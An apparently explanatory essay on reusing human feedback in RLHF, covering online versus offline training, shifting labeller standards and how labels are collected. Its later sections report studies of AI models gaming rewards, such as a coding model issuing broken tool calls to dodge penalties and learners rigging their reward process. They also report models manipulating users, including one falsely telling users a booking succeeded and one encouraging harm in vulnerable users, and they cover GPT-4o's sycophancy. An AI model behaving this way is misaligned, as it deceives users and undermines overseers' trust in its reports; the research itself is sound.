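In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that a reward model became unreliable as they trained a language model against it. They split a set of comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model to score well on one of the reward models. At first the two reward models gave the language model similar scores, but later the one used in training scored it higher. Both halves came from the same pool of labels, so a change in the labeling standard can't explain the difference.

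Anthropic collected labels in rounds. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Anthropic gathered 44,000 of these comparisons with its first model and 52,000 with a system that wrote several replies, usually 16, and used a reward model to pick among them. Another 22,000 came from RLHF models that the team updated about once a week for five weeks. After each round, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies on the whole collection.

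To test whether the later data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the first model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

In this test, people both gave the labels and judged the results, which is rare in this literature. But the test can't separate the effect of coverage from the effects of other changes. Bai and colleagues expect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate. If standards had also moved, the later labels would have been closer to those of the people who judged the finished policies. The test also doesn't show that the old labels helped, because neither policy used the newest comparisons alone.

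The final reward model, trained on all the data, correctly predicted 74% of choices in held-out comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the later replies being better, which made them harder to tell apart.

In one set of comparisons between models, Bai and colleagues found smaller gaps in quality than in an earlier experiment. They think the main cause was a change in how the models sampled their words, but add that crowdworkers' expectations may also have changed, because the workers had mostly been using better models before this test. A change in standards that affected both replies equally would leave the gap between them the same, so expectations could shrink the gaps only by making the replies seem less different.

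Other projects have pooled labels from successive rounds in a similar way. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of training an agent to build towers when people asked. The researchers collected 55,000 episodes, fitted a reward model to people's feedback on them, and trained a new agent. They then added feedback on the new agent to the old data and repeated the process. Pooling is riskier for this kind of task than for single replies, because a tower that impressed people in the first round might have looked ordinary in the second.

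*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat model, describes collecting human preference comparisons weekly and holding out 1,000 from each batch as a test set. A developer could use such test sets to check whether a reward model trained on early batches still predicts people's choices in later ones. If accuracy dropped, the cause could be answers unlike those in the early batches, pairs of answers closer in quality, or a change in the standard people used to judge them.

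*RLHF Workflow* (2024) turns the practice into a general recipe. Developers start from any stored comparisons they have and collect more in every round. The paper attributes the benefit of new data to better exploration, meaning that the data covers more of the possible answers.

### Why do fresh answers help when the judge never changes?

Most experiments that compare online with offline training don't collect fresh human labels. The learner writes new answers as it trains, and a fixed reward model or other AI rater judges them. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note this about their own setting in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* and classify such training as a form of offline reinforcement learning. These experiments provide evidence about coverage but almost none about shifting human baselines, because the judge's standard can't change.

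In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human raters to relabel four datasets of paired answers. In offline training, a smaller language model learned directly from these pairs. In online training, the researchers fitted another preference model to the same pairs and used it to judge new answers from the model being trained. When the online and offline models had moved equally far from the starting model, the online ones generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets.

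Tang and colleagues also tested whether the online data worked better because they were more varied. They saved every labeled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the collection. If the new policy sees the pairs in their original order, it goes through the same updates as the online run and ends up in the same place. But when the researchers shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The pairs and labels were identical, so their overall coverage and meaning can't explain the difference. Shuffling broke the match between each pair and what the policy was doing at that point in its training, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

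Newer data can be worse than older data. Tang and colleagues trained a policy from the starting model on pairs in which both answers came from the finished online policy, and it improved only slightly. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. A team that restarts training from an early model might therefore get more improvement from comparisons of that model's own answers than from comparisons of excellent recent ones.

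These results depend on the training method. Shuffled online data worked about as well as online training when the policy learned by imitating the winner of each pair. Under the original method, shuffled data closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks tested when the policies were about 16 times larger.

The preference model used for online training became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. Accuracy here means agreement with the 11-billion-parameter judge. Because that judge never changed, the drop came from the original data's poor coverage of the policy's newer outputs, not from a change in the standard.

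### When freshness matters most

Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh answers help most when the starting model is unlikely to write the best answers. In one test, the reward favoured the shortest answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, and policies learned faster from more recent samples. In another, the reward favoured answers of average length, which the model already wrote often, and the age of the samples made little difference. Freshness mattered even more when the researchers cut most of the labelled answers short, so that the labelled data no longer resembled what the starting model would write.

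They also tested how many times a learner could reuse the same sample. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the influence of outdated samples, did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. A simpler method, which imitates the best of several answers, learned faster with two passes than with one, but too many passes made it perform worse.

It is puzzling at first that fresh answers help, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels used to fit it, and sampling from the learner adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this point in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They also prove that online and offline training have the same best solution under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of preferences.

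Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation for the gap in practice is that judging an output is often easier than producing one. A model may need only a simple rule to recognise a good summary, but a much more complicated one to write it. Online training learns the simple rule from the labels, then searches for a policy that satisfies it. They tested several explanations on a summarisation task and found the least evidence against this one.

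Their argument also limits what fresh samples can do about old labels. Online training can help a learner find behaviour that scores well under last year's labels, including behaviour nobody had seen at the time. But it can't show that people would now choose differently, so if their standard has changed, the learner only gets better at meeting the old one.

### How old can the samples be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the age of the samples directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and changed how often the latest version of the model took over writing new answers. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer. For ordinary requests, an existing reward model scored each answer, and GPT-4o judged the trained models on AlpacaEval, a chat test.

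| When the latest model takes over | Mathematics problems solved (Math500) | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Training too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 62.8% |

Samples that were up to ten training steps old worked nearly as well as new ones, and on the mathematics problems even a hundred steps made no clear difference. If the same holds with human judges, a team can send them answers in batches rather than at every step. But the result doesn't show how long a human judgement stays valid, because the scores came from a program that checks sums and a reward model that nobody updates, and neither gets stricter over time.

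Fresh answers also don't correct a judge's mistakes. The reward model in this study tended to favour longer answers, and the answers grew longer during online and semi-online training.

### Can comparisons between weak answers still be useful?

Old labels usually compare answers written by weaker models. A stronger model that copied the winning answers might get worse. Suppose the two answers in an old pair deserve scores of 3 and 5, while the new model usually writes answers worth 7. Copying the winner would lower the new model's scores towards 5. But if the winner is better because the old model checked its facts, the new model could learn to check facts more often and improve beyond 7.

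*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that training on preferences can improve a model even when the chosen answers are weak, because the model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. It also discusses earlier work in which models improved at knowledge puzzles and at writing biographies after training on pairs where both answers were wrong but one was closer to the truth.

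This makes the age of a comparison less of a worry than the quality of its answers might suggest. But the difference between the answers must still matter at the higher level. If weak answers mostly won because they contained fewer spelling mistakes, a model that always spells correctly would learn little from them. Tang and colleagues also found that a large difference in quality between two answers wasn't enough to make offline training work well when neither answer came from the starting model. Their policies were much smaller than today's models, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

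### What theory says about mixing old and new data

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much stored data a learner needs when each attempt at a task has a single overall score. Leaving aside smaller terms, the loss compared with the best policy is at most proportional to

H² × √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps in the task, n is the number of attempts, and C measures coverage in much the same way as the ratio above. If C rises from 4 to 400, the learner needs 100 times as many attempts for the same guarantee. Comparisons between attempts give a similar result.

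The formula assumes that every score is correct on average for one fixed reward function, no matter when people gave it. Under that assumption, a large enough dataset can make up for poor coverage, as long as C is finite. But more data can't make up for a standard that changes over time. In the pooled ratings above, the middle action would keep its one-point lead no matter how large n became.

Other research considers how much to trust the people who gave the old labels. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, combines stored preferences from raters of varying competence with learning from new data, and shows that modelling the raters' competence can help. For example, suppose one of two answers is 2 points better, and the learner starts by treating each as equally likely to be the better one. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks the better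 answer 88% of the time, so the learner should assign an 88% probability to the rater's choice being better. If a careless rater chooses as if the gap were only a tenth as large, that probability should be only 55%.

However, competence in this sense doesn't protect against a moving standard. A careful labeller who rated hundreds of answers last year, always by strict comparison with last year's model, would look highly competent, but their ratings would still mislead a reward model trained on them together with this year's ratings. Discounting unreliable raters reduces noise, but it doesn't correct the consistent shift that a moving standard causes in reliable people's ratings.

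Old demonstrations are less prone to this problem because nobody has graded them against the learner. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) uses recordings of an expert to narrow down the policies worth trying, then collects comparisons online. It proves that the learner's total shortfall over a fixed number of online rounds approaches zero as the number of recordings grows. The recordings have to come from an expert, which rules out most behaviour by earlier versions of a learner.

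A team that can collect only a few new comparisons also has to choose which answers to pair. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that comparing the current policy with a fixed, poor one can be wasteful. If the new answer is 8 points better, labellers will choose it more than 99.9% of the time, so their choices will reveal little about how to improve it. Li and Yan propose pairing an answer from the current policy with one from the policy just before it. Their guarantees cover a simplified problem with a limited set of possible answers and a fixed reward. Such pairs would also help if standards move, because a labeller would judge both versions of the learner at the same time and by the same standard.

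### Ratings from live users

Feedback from the users of a released product covers the current model's behavior very well, because people judge its responses to their own requests. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so a change in users' standards doesn't cancel out as it would in a comparison of two answers. The effect could be large. Chatbot Arena voters seem to have become more demanding about as fast as the models improved, so a reward model fitted to approval or rejection across the whole period could score the newer answers hardly any higher than the old ones.

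The same votes suggest that an unchanged model would seem to get worse, since people rejected the same pairs of models more often over time. A company that watched only its approval rate might start fixing a model that worked as well as before. The mix of users and requests can also change, and ordinary product ratings make it hard to tell these causes apart.

Live ratings are safer if the developer uses them at once and discards them, as the original COACH does. Replaying them later, as Deep COACH does, would combine ratings given against different baselines.

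Another option is to use the average score of a group of answers as the baseline. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that Lanchantin and colleagues also tested, samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average score from each answer's score. If a user rated all of them in one sitting, this would remove the effect of that user's general strictness. Few users would rate eight answers to one question, but some might choose between two, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did at each turn of a conversation.

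Developers can also use live requests without the users' ratings. Lanchantin and colleagues took their chat prompts from a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT and used the reward model to score the answers. This covers more of what people ask, but it doesn't correct any outdated standards in the reward model.

### Which labels are safe to reuse?

Whether old labels can be reused depends on the type of label, the task and the age of the data. In the table below, "recent" data come from the current model or a slightly older one, and "old" data come from a clearly weaker model. The verdicts assume that people still want the same things and that only their standard of comparison may have changed. The verdicts for multi-step tasks rest more on theory than on experiments with people.

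| Label | Task | Recent data | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers to the same prompt | Single reply | Safe: the baseline cancels and the answers resemble what the model writes now | Usually safe in meaning, but coverage may be poor: add comparisons of current answers |
| Choice between two unfinished attempts from the same state | Conversation, robot or agent task | Mostly safe: people's idea of how the learner will continue has had little time to change | Risky: people may have preferred a cautious step because they expected a weaker learner to continue |
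| Choice between segments with different starting points | Robot, game or agent task | Risky: the learner may be much better in one situation than the other, so the baselines differ | Unsafe without correction: the baselines may also have moved by different amounts |
| Single rating, such as a thumbs-up | Single reply | Usable within a short period: the standard has had little time to move | Unsafe to pool: the same answer may have earned praise then and criticism now |
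| Single rating of a step | Robot, game or agent task | Safest when used once, on the policy that earned it: stored praise can reward going in circles | Unsafe: both the baseline and the expected continuation may have changed |
| Automatic check | Mathematics or code with a reliable test | Safe: the standard is fixed | Safe in meaning, but less useful: the model may now solve every old problem, which leaves no wrong answers to learn from |
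| Expert demonstration | Any task the expert performs well | Safe: nobody graded it against the learner | Usually safe, unless the expert simplified the task for a beginner or the learner now faces new situations |

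## How can feedback that tracks progress lead to a misaligned system?

Outdated ratings can make a learner worse at its job. A misaligned system is a more serious problem because it competently does something its developers or users don't want. Feedback that tracks progress could contribute to misalignment in several ways, and the evidence ranges from incidents in commercial products to untested arguments. Most of the incidents have a simpler explanation than changing standards. For example, if people reward flattery, a learner will flatter them more whether or not their standards change.

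### Praise for behaviour that is less bad than before

Suppose a chatbot used to invent five sources per answer and now invents one. Labellers who remember the old version give most of the new answers a thumbs-up. Once the chatbot has learned to answer without inventing anything, the same labellers give a thumbs-down to most answers with even one invented source.

| Answer | Early ratings | Late ratings | Approval in the pooled data | Approval by the current standard |
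|---|---|---|---|---|
| One invented source | 800, of which 90% positive | 200, of which 10% positive | 74% | 10% |
| No invented sources | None | 1,000, of which 90% positive | 90% | 90% |

A reward model fitted to the pooled ratings still scores honest answers higher, but by 16 percentage points instead of 80. Suppose an invented source makes an answer look more complete, which adds 20 points to its approval. Inventing the source then raises approval from 90% to 94% under the pooled ratings, but lowers it from 90% to 30% under the labellers' current standard. A developer who checked only that the reward model ranks honest answers above dishonest ones would miss this problem.

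The dog experiment showed that people praise flawed steps that improve on worse ones. The best evidence that stored praise can then do harm is the TAMER-controlled TurtleBot that drove off after its trainer rewarded it for staying still. But MacGlashan and colleagues designed that case to expose the flaw. Apparently no one has traced a fault in a released language model to praise for improvement.

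Old praise does harm when it is reused, rather than when it is given. The riskiest case may be a project that stops labelling while the chatbot still invents one source per answer, because no later criticism will correct the praise. Comparisons between answers with one and five invented sources would at least be evidence that fewer is better, whereas the thumbs-up ratings are evidence that inventing one is fine.

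### Messages treated as payoffs

In the garden experiments, people gave praise in a way that let a dog gain net reward by walking in circles, and they kept doing so even when learners exploited it. Developers of commercial products have since run into related problems.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a language model on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, and users often sent them to end a conversation warmly. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

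In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. But too much weight on hearts could also teach the model to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users may send a heart at the end of a chat to mean "thanks, goodbye", so rewarding hearts can also reward the model for saying goodbye more often.

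Poor prediction does not explain this problem, because the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. None of those versions was trained directly for hearts, though, so hearts may have been a better sign of satisfaction then. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. On the researchers' own tests, helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and safety fell by a similar amount in both versions trained for hearts.

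Missing feedback can also act as a reward when the alternative is a penalty. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that Cursor retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. To read a file or run a command, the model has to issue a correctly formed request, called a tool call. The developers originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

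Suppose an edit has a 70% chance of earning −1 and a 30% chance of earning +1. Its expected reward is −0.4, so a learner that maximises reward will avoid the edit if it can earn zero by doing something else. The developers fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward for edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users want their work done, so each trick effectively alerts the developers to a flaw. This is plausible for a model that stops editing code, which the developers could see on a chart, but less reassuring for behaviour that users enjoy.

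Neither company's problem required a moving standard, but a moving standard could make such problems worse. MacGlashan and colleagues note that once a learner is optimal, marks that match the advantage are all zero or negative. A learner that maximises marks would then score no higher by doing the task well than by avoiding feedback.

### Small mistakes about people, large mistakes about their goals

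Any method that infers what people want from what they do needs a model of how their wishes affect their behaviour. Such models are never exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much these errors matter in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They used demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, rather than ratings. The learner assumes a model of the person and picks the reward parameters, θ, that make the demonstrated actions most probable.

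When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a tiny mistake in the model of the person can provably cause a large error in θ. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, yet for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

Suppose a demonstration contains a steering angle of 12.3071 degrees, and under the assumed model this implies that the driver wants to go to the beach. But when the real driver wants to go to the hospital, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an angle extremely close to 12.3071. If that range of angles is narrow enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour. Because the demonstration contains exactly that angle, however, the driver almost certainly wants to go to the hospital.

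This driver is highly contrived, because the habit applies only at the angle that happens to be in the data. Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as a goal becomes more important, an action that has started to lose its appeal never regains it. If the constant c measures how strongly the condition holds, then

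average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Halving it halves the limit on the error. But the limit can be very loose. If the mistake concerns what the person believes their actions will do, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

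times the size of the mistake. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 100,000 times the mistake, which guarantees very little.

The experiments were more reassuring than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated chance, cared too much about the near future or were still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from ten real people playing a moon-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model of the person came closer to their real behaviour, with no sudden failures. However, each test had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, and a chatbot's reward model can go wrong in far more ways.

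In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrongly assuming a person is rational apart from random errors did much more harm than the irrationality itself. In their example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. If the robot knew the person was short-sighted, it would not draw this conclusion.

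Treating progress-based marks as fixed rewards is the same kind of mistake, and it may not be small over a long project. If standards rise as fast as the learner improves, the assumed standard will eventually be off by the full amount of the learner's improvement. A wrong belief about what the learner can do adds another error.

The clearest failure with real people's judgements came from the delivery game, where assuming that people compared partial returns led to a policy that did far worse than driving at random. That mistake was about how people compare clips rather than about a moving standard. Apparently nobody has measured how much a moving standard distorts the goal that a learner infers.

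### Could a learner relapse on purpose?

Suppose a trainer judges each week's work against the week before. A recovery scores +5 and a relapse only −3, perhaps because the trainer wants to be encouraging. Steady good work scores nothing, because it is no longer an improvement. A learner that alternates between bad and good weeks gains 2 points per cycle, so after ten cycles it is 20 points ahead of a learner whose work stayed good.

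If a relapse cost 5 points, each cycle would add up to zero. This is true even if the trainer's expectations change slowly. Let q be the quality of a week's work and b the quality the trainer expects, so that the mark is f = q − b. After each week, b moves a fraction w of the way towards q, which means that it changes by wf. Adding up the marks over any period gives

sum of marks = (final b − initial b) / w

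A relapse followed by a recovery that returns b to its starting value therefore earns exactly zero, whatever happens in between. Discounting makes the relapse a net loss, because the punishment comes before the praise. So with this kind of feedback, lowering the trainer's expectations benefits the learner only if praise for improving outweighs punishment for getting worse.

There is little evidence that people reward improvement more strongly than they punish decline. In the dog experiment, average praise for improving was about as strong as average punishment for getting worse, though the groups were small and the two changes in behaviour were not the same size. Prospect theory predicts that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, in which case a learner would lose more reward by relapsing than it would gain by improving again.

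Praise that never fades completely would also help. If the trainer in the example gave 1 point for every steady good week, staying good would earn 2 points over a two-week cycle, as much as relapsing and recovering. The garden experiments suggest that people keep praising good behaviour.

Even with lopsided marks, most learners would have no incentive to relapse, because they don't plan across updates. Suppose the learner updates its policy at the end of each week, using only that week's marks. The −3 for the relapse makes bad work less likely, and the +5 for the recovery makes good work more likely. Both updates favour good work, because the algorithm doesn't credit the relapse with the later +5.

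The incentive can appear if something adds up feedback across the whole cycle. COACH's slow-fading trace does this over several minutes. A learner that plans ahead within one long episode would too, if the trainer's expectations change during it. A developer who ran many versions of a learner and kept those that earned the most praise over all of training could accidentally select for relapses. A model that understood its own training might, in principle, work out that relapsing would earn it more praise.

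The closest experiments seem to be in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). They studied learners that can change their own future inputs, as a recommender system does when it changes its users' tastes or drives some of them away. They found that meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learner learns, can reveal hidden incentives to do this. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners scored higher by changing their own inputs.

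Q-learning, which has no such outer process, also sometimes failed tests for this behaviour, so developers can't assume that a learner is safe just because nobody designed it to plan across updates. Both kinds of learner passed the tests after the researchers applied a countermeasure. But these experiments didn't involve a trainer whose standards followed the learner's progress, so deliberate relapse is still hypothetical.

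### Choosing whom to ask

A learner that earns rewards while people are still teaching it what to value can influence their teaching more directly, through its own actions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who will adopt whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker earns a reward of 10, and success as a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can choose their own goal by choosing whom to ask.

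Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. A process is unriggable if the learner can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with:

E[learned reward function | history so far, policy] is the same for every policy

A stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. The right reward function R must then depend only on facts about the environment, μ, and the learner's actions can only help it discover those facts:

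P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. The child's choice of which parent to ask still affects the outcome when the parents disagree, but it can't push the outcome in a preferred direction on average.

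An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides which side a chess program plays, and the program earns a reward if that side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will swap the rewards.

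Armstrong and colleagues tested a version of the career example on a grid where every step reduces the reward by 0.1. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a learner with a riggable process walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided both of them. Until it asked, it gave each goal a weight of one half, so it valued going straight for the banker's money at 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, which either parent would have named, the same trip was worth −0.1.

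Armstrong and colleagues propose to fix this by defining the goal as what people would have said if the learner had followed some fixed policy, such as doing nothing. The learner can still affect what people actually say, but this no longer changes its goal. But developers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, as they do in ordinary RLHF projects by adding new labels every week.

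If a learner takes feedback that tracks progress at face value, the training process is riggable, meaning that the learner has some control over which goal it learns. A learner that starts badly could earn lenient marks and so acquire an easier goal. But if the learner correctly allows for the trainer's moving baseline, a bad start changes the marks without changing the goal it infers from them.

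### When people's wishes change

Correcting for the baseline won't help if the learner changes what people actually want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adds the person's state of mind, θ, to the usual model. The learner's actions can change θ, and a person in state θ has the reward function R_θ. The difficulty is deciding which R_θ to use when evaluating each action.

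Suppose a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, so the system gets a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer who enjoys such content, so every later recommendation of this kind earns 100. If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment and plans at least three steps ahead, it will convert him.

Using only the wishes Bob had at the start can trap people, although it seems safer. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and try to win him back if he changes his mind. Relying on original wishes can also make people miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, however unhappy he becomes.

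Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either can encourage unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A system that considers only its next reward won't give up reward now to change someone's tastes for later. But it will still show clickbait, which gets an immediate click and loses the user's trust afterwards. So a learner that can't plan a relapse may still influence people in ways that bring immediate reward.

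These arguments use small invented examples, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that matching them to real training methods requires simplifications. They also point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

### Seeking approval from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the current model talked to these users and then learned from the conversations they rated especially well or badly. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training.

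Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. In another setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that didn't work. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the failed attempt, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation and gave them that encouragement, while treating the other 98% properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

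Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the result, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the settings are unrealistic. They argue that the concern still holds if a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. The models learned to manipulate users because manipulation earned approval, and this result doesn't depend on a moving standard. The users judged conversations of one or two turns and had no record of how earlier versions of the model behaved. KTO, the training method, does have a moving reference point,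 but preliminary tests with a different method gave similar results.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A milder problem affected real users soon afterwards, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Its replies flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

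OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes only the ratings.

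The update also did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because these users had responded well.

Neither this account nor the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), mentions changing standards as a cause. Users liked agreeable answers and training produced more of them, which is enough to explain the incident. The first statement says that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy flattery in the first conversation and tire of it by the tenth. The drop in their ratings would then be a useful warning, and a developer who treated it as a shift in their baseline and corrected for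 it would miss the problem.

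## How can labels be collected so that their meaning is known?

A developer who doesn't know what standard people used can either build a better model of how they judge or collect labels in a way that leads people to judge as the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do the second, using the delivery game and variants of it: showing labellers the quantity a preference model is based on, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question.

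The table shows how often the intended model predicted people's choices correctly.

| Method | People (method / control) | Intended model | Control group | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | 39 / 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the quantity | 43 / 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train, then label the same game | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train, then label the same game | 10 / 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
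| Train, then label a new game | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train, then label a new game | 10 / 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 9 / 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | 9 / 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reword, in a game with random tunnels | 10 / 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reword, in a game with random tunnels | 10 / 10 | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

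### Showing the numbers and training people to use them

In the first experiment, each clip came with either its score or its "opportunity cost", the points lost compared with the best route. Nobody told participants to use these numbers, but their choices moved strongly towards the model that matched the number shown (p < 0.01 for both). A developer can't normally do this, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the developer is collecting labels to learn. But the experiment shows that people's choices can be influenced substantially, which makes the more practical methods worth trying.

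For the second experiment, participants worked out the relevant quantity for several clips, studied an example, and labelled two sets of six practice pairs with feedback on whether they had followed the rule. This is more training than most labellers get. In a short course on survey methods and AI data, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) describes common practice as written instructions without feedback, followed immediately by real work.

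Training worked for both models in the game people had trained on. But the trained groups also answered a different question that restated the rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the question.

A developer could more easily train labellers on an invented game, where the right answers are known, and then have them label the real task. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave people the same lessons in the delivery game, then asked them to label clips from a space game with different rewards. Training people to judge by partial return carried over to the space game, but training them to judge by regret had no effect there.

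The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 and the partial return group rated it at 1.2, on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult". The regret group was also less confident about working out regret than the partial return group was about working out partial return. But 2.4 is near the easy end, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. There was also little room for improvement, since regret already predicted 73% of the control group's choices and at most 76% in any experiment.

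Labels that fit a model better don't always produce a better learner. After partial return training in the delivery game, the labels still often led to poor policies, because it was impossible to tell from most pairs whether an extra move lost or gained points. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one clip reached the destination early.

### Changing only the question

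Rewording the question is the easiest method and had the weakest results. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards partial return (p = 0.02). Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no reliable effect on how well regret predicted choices.

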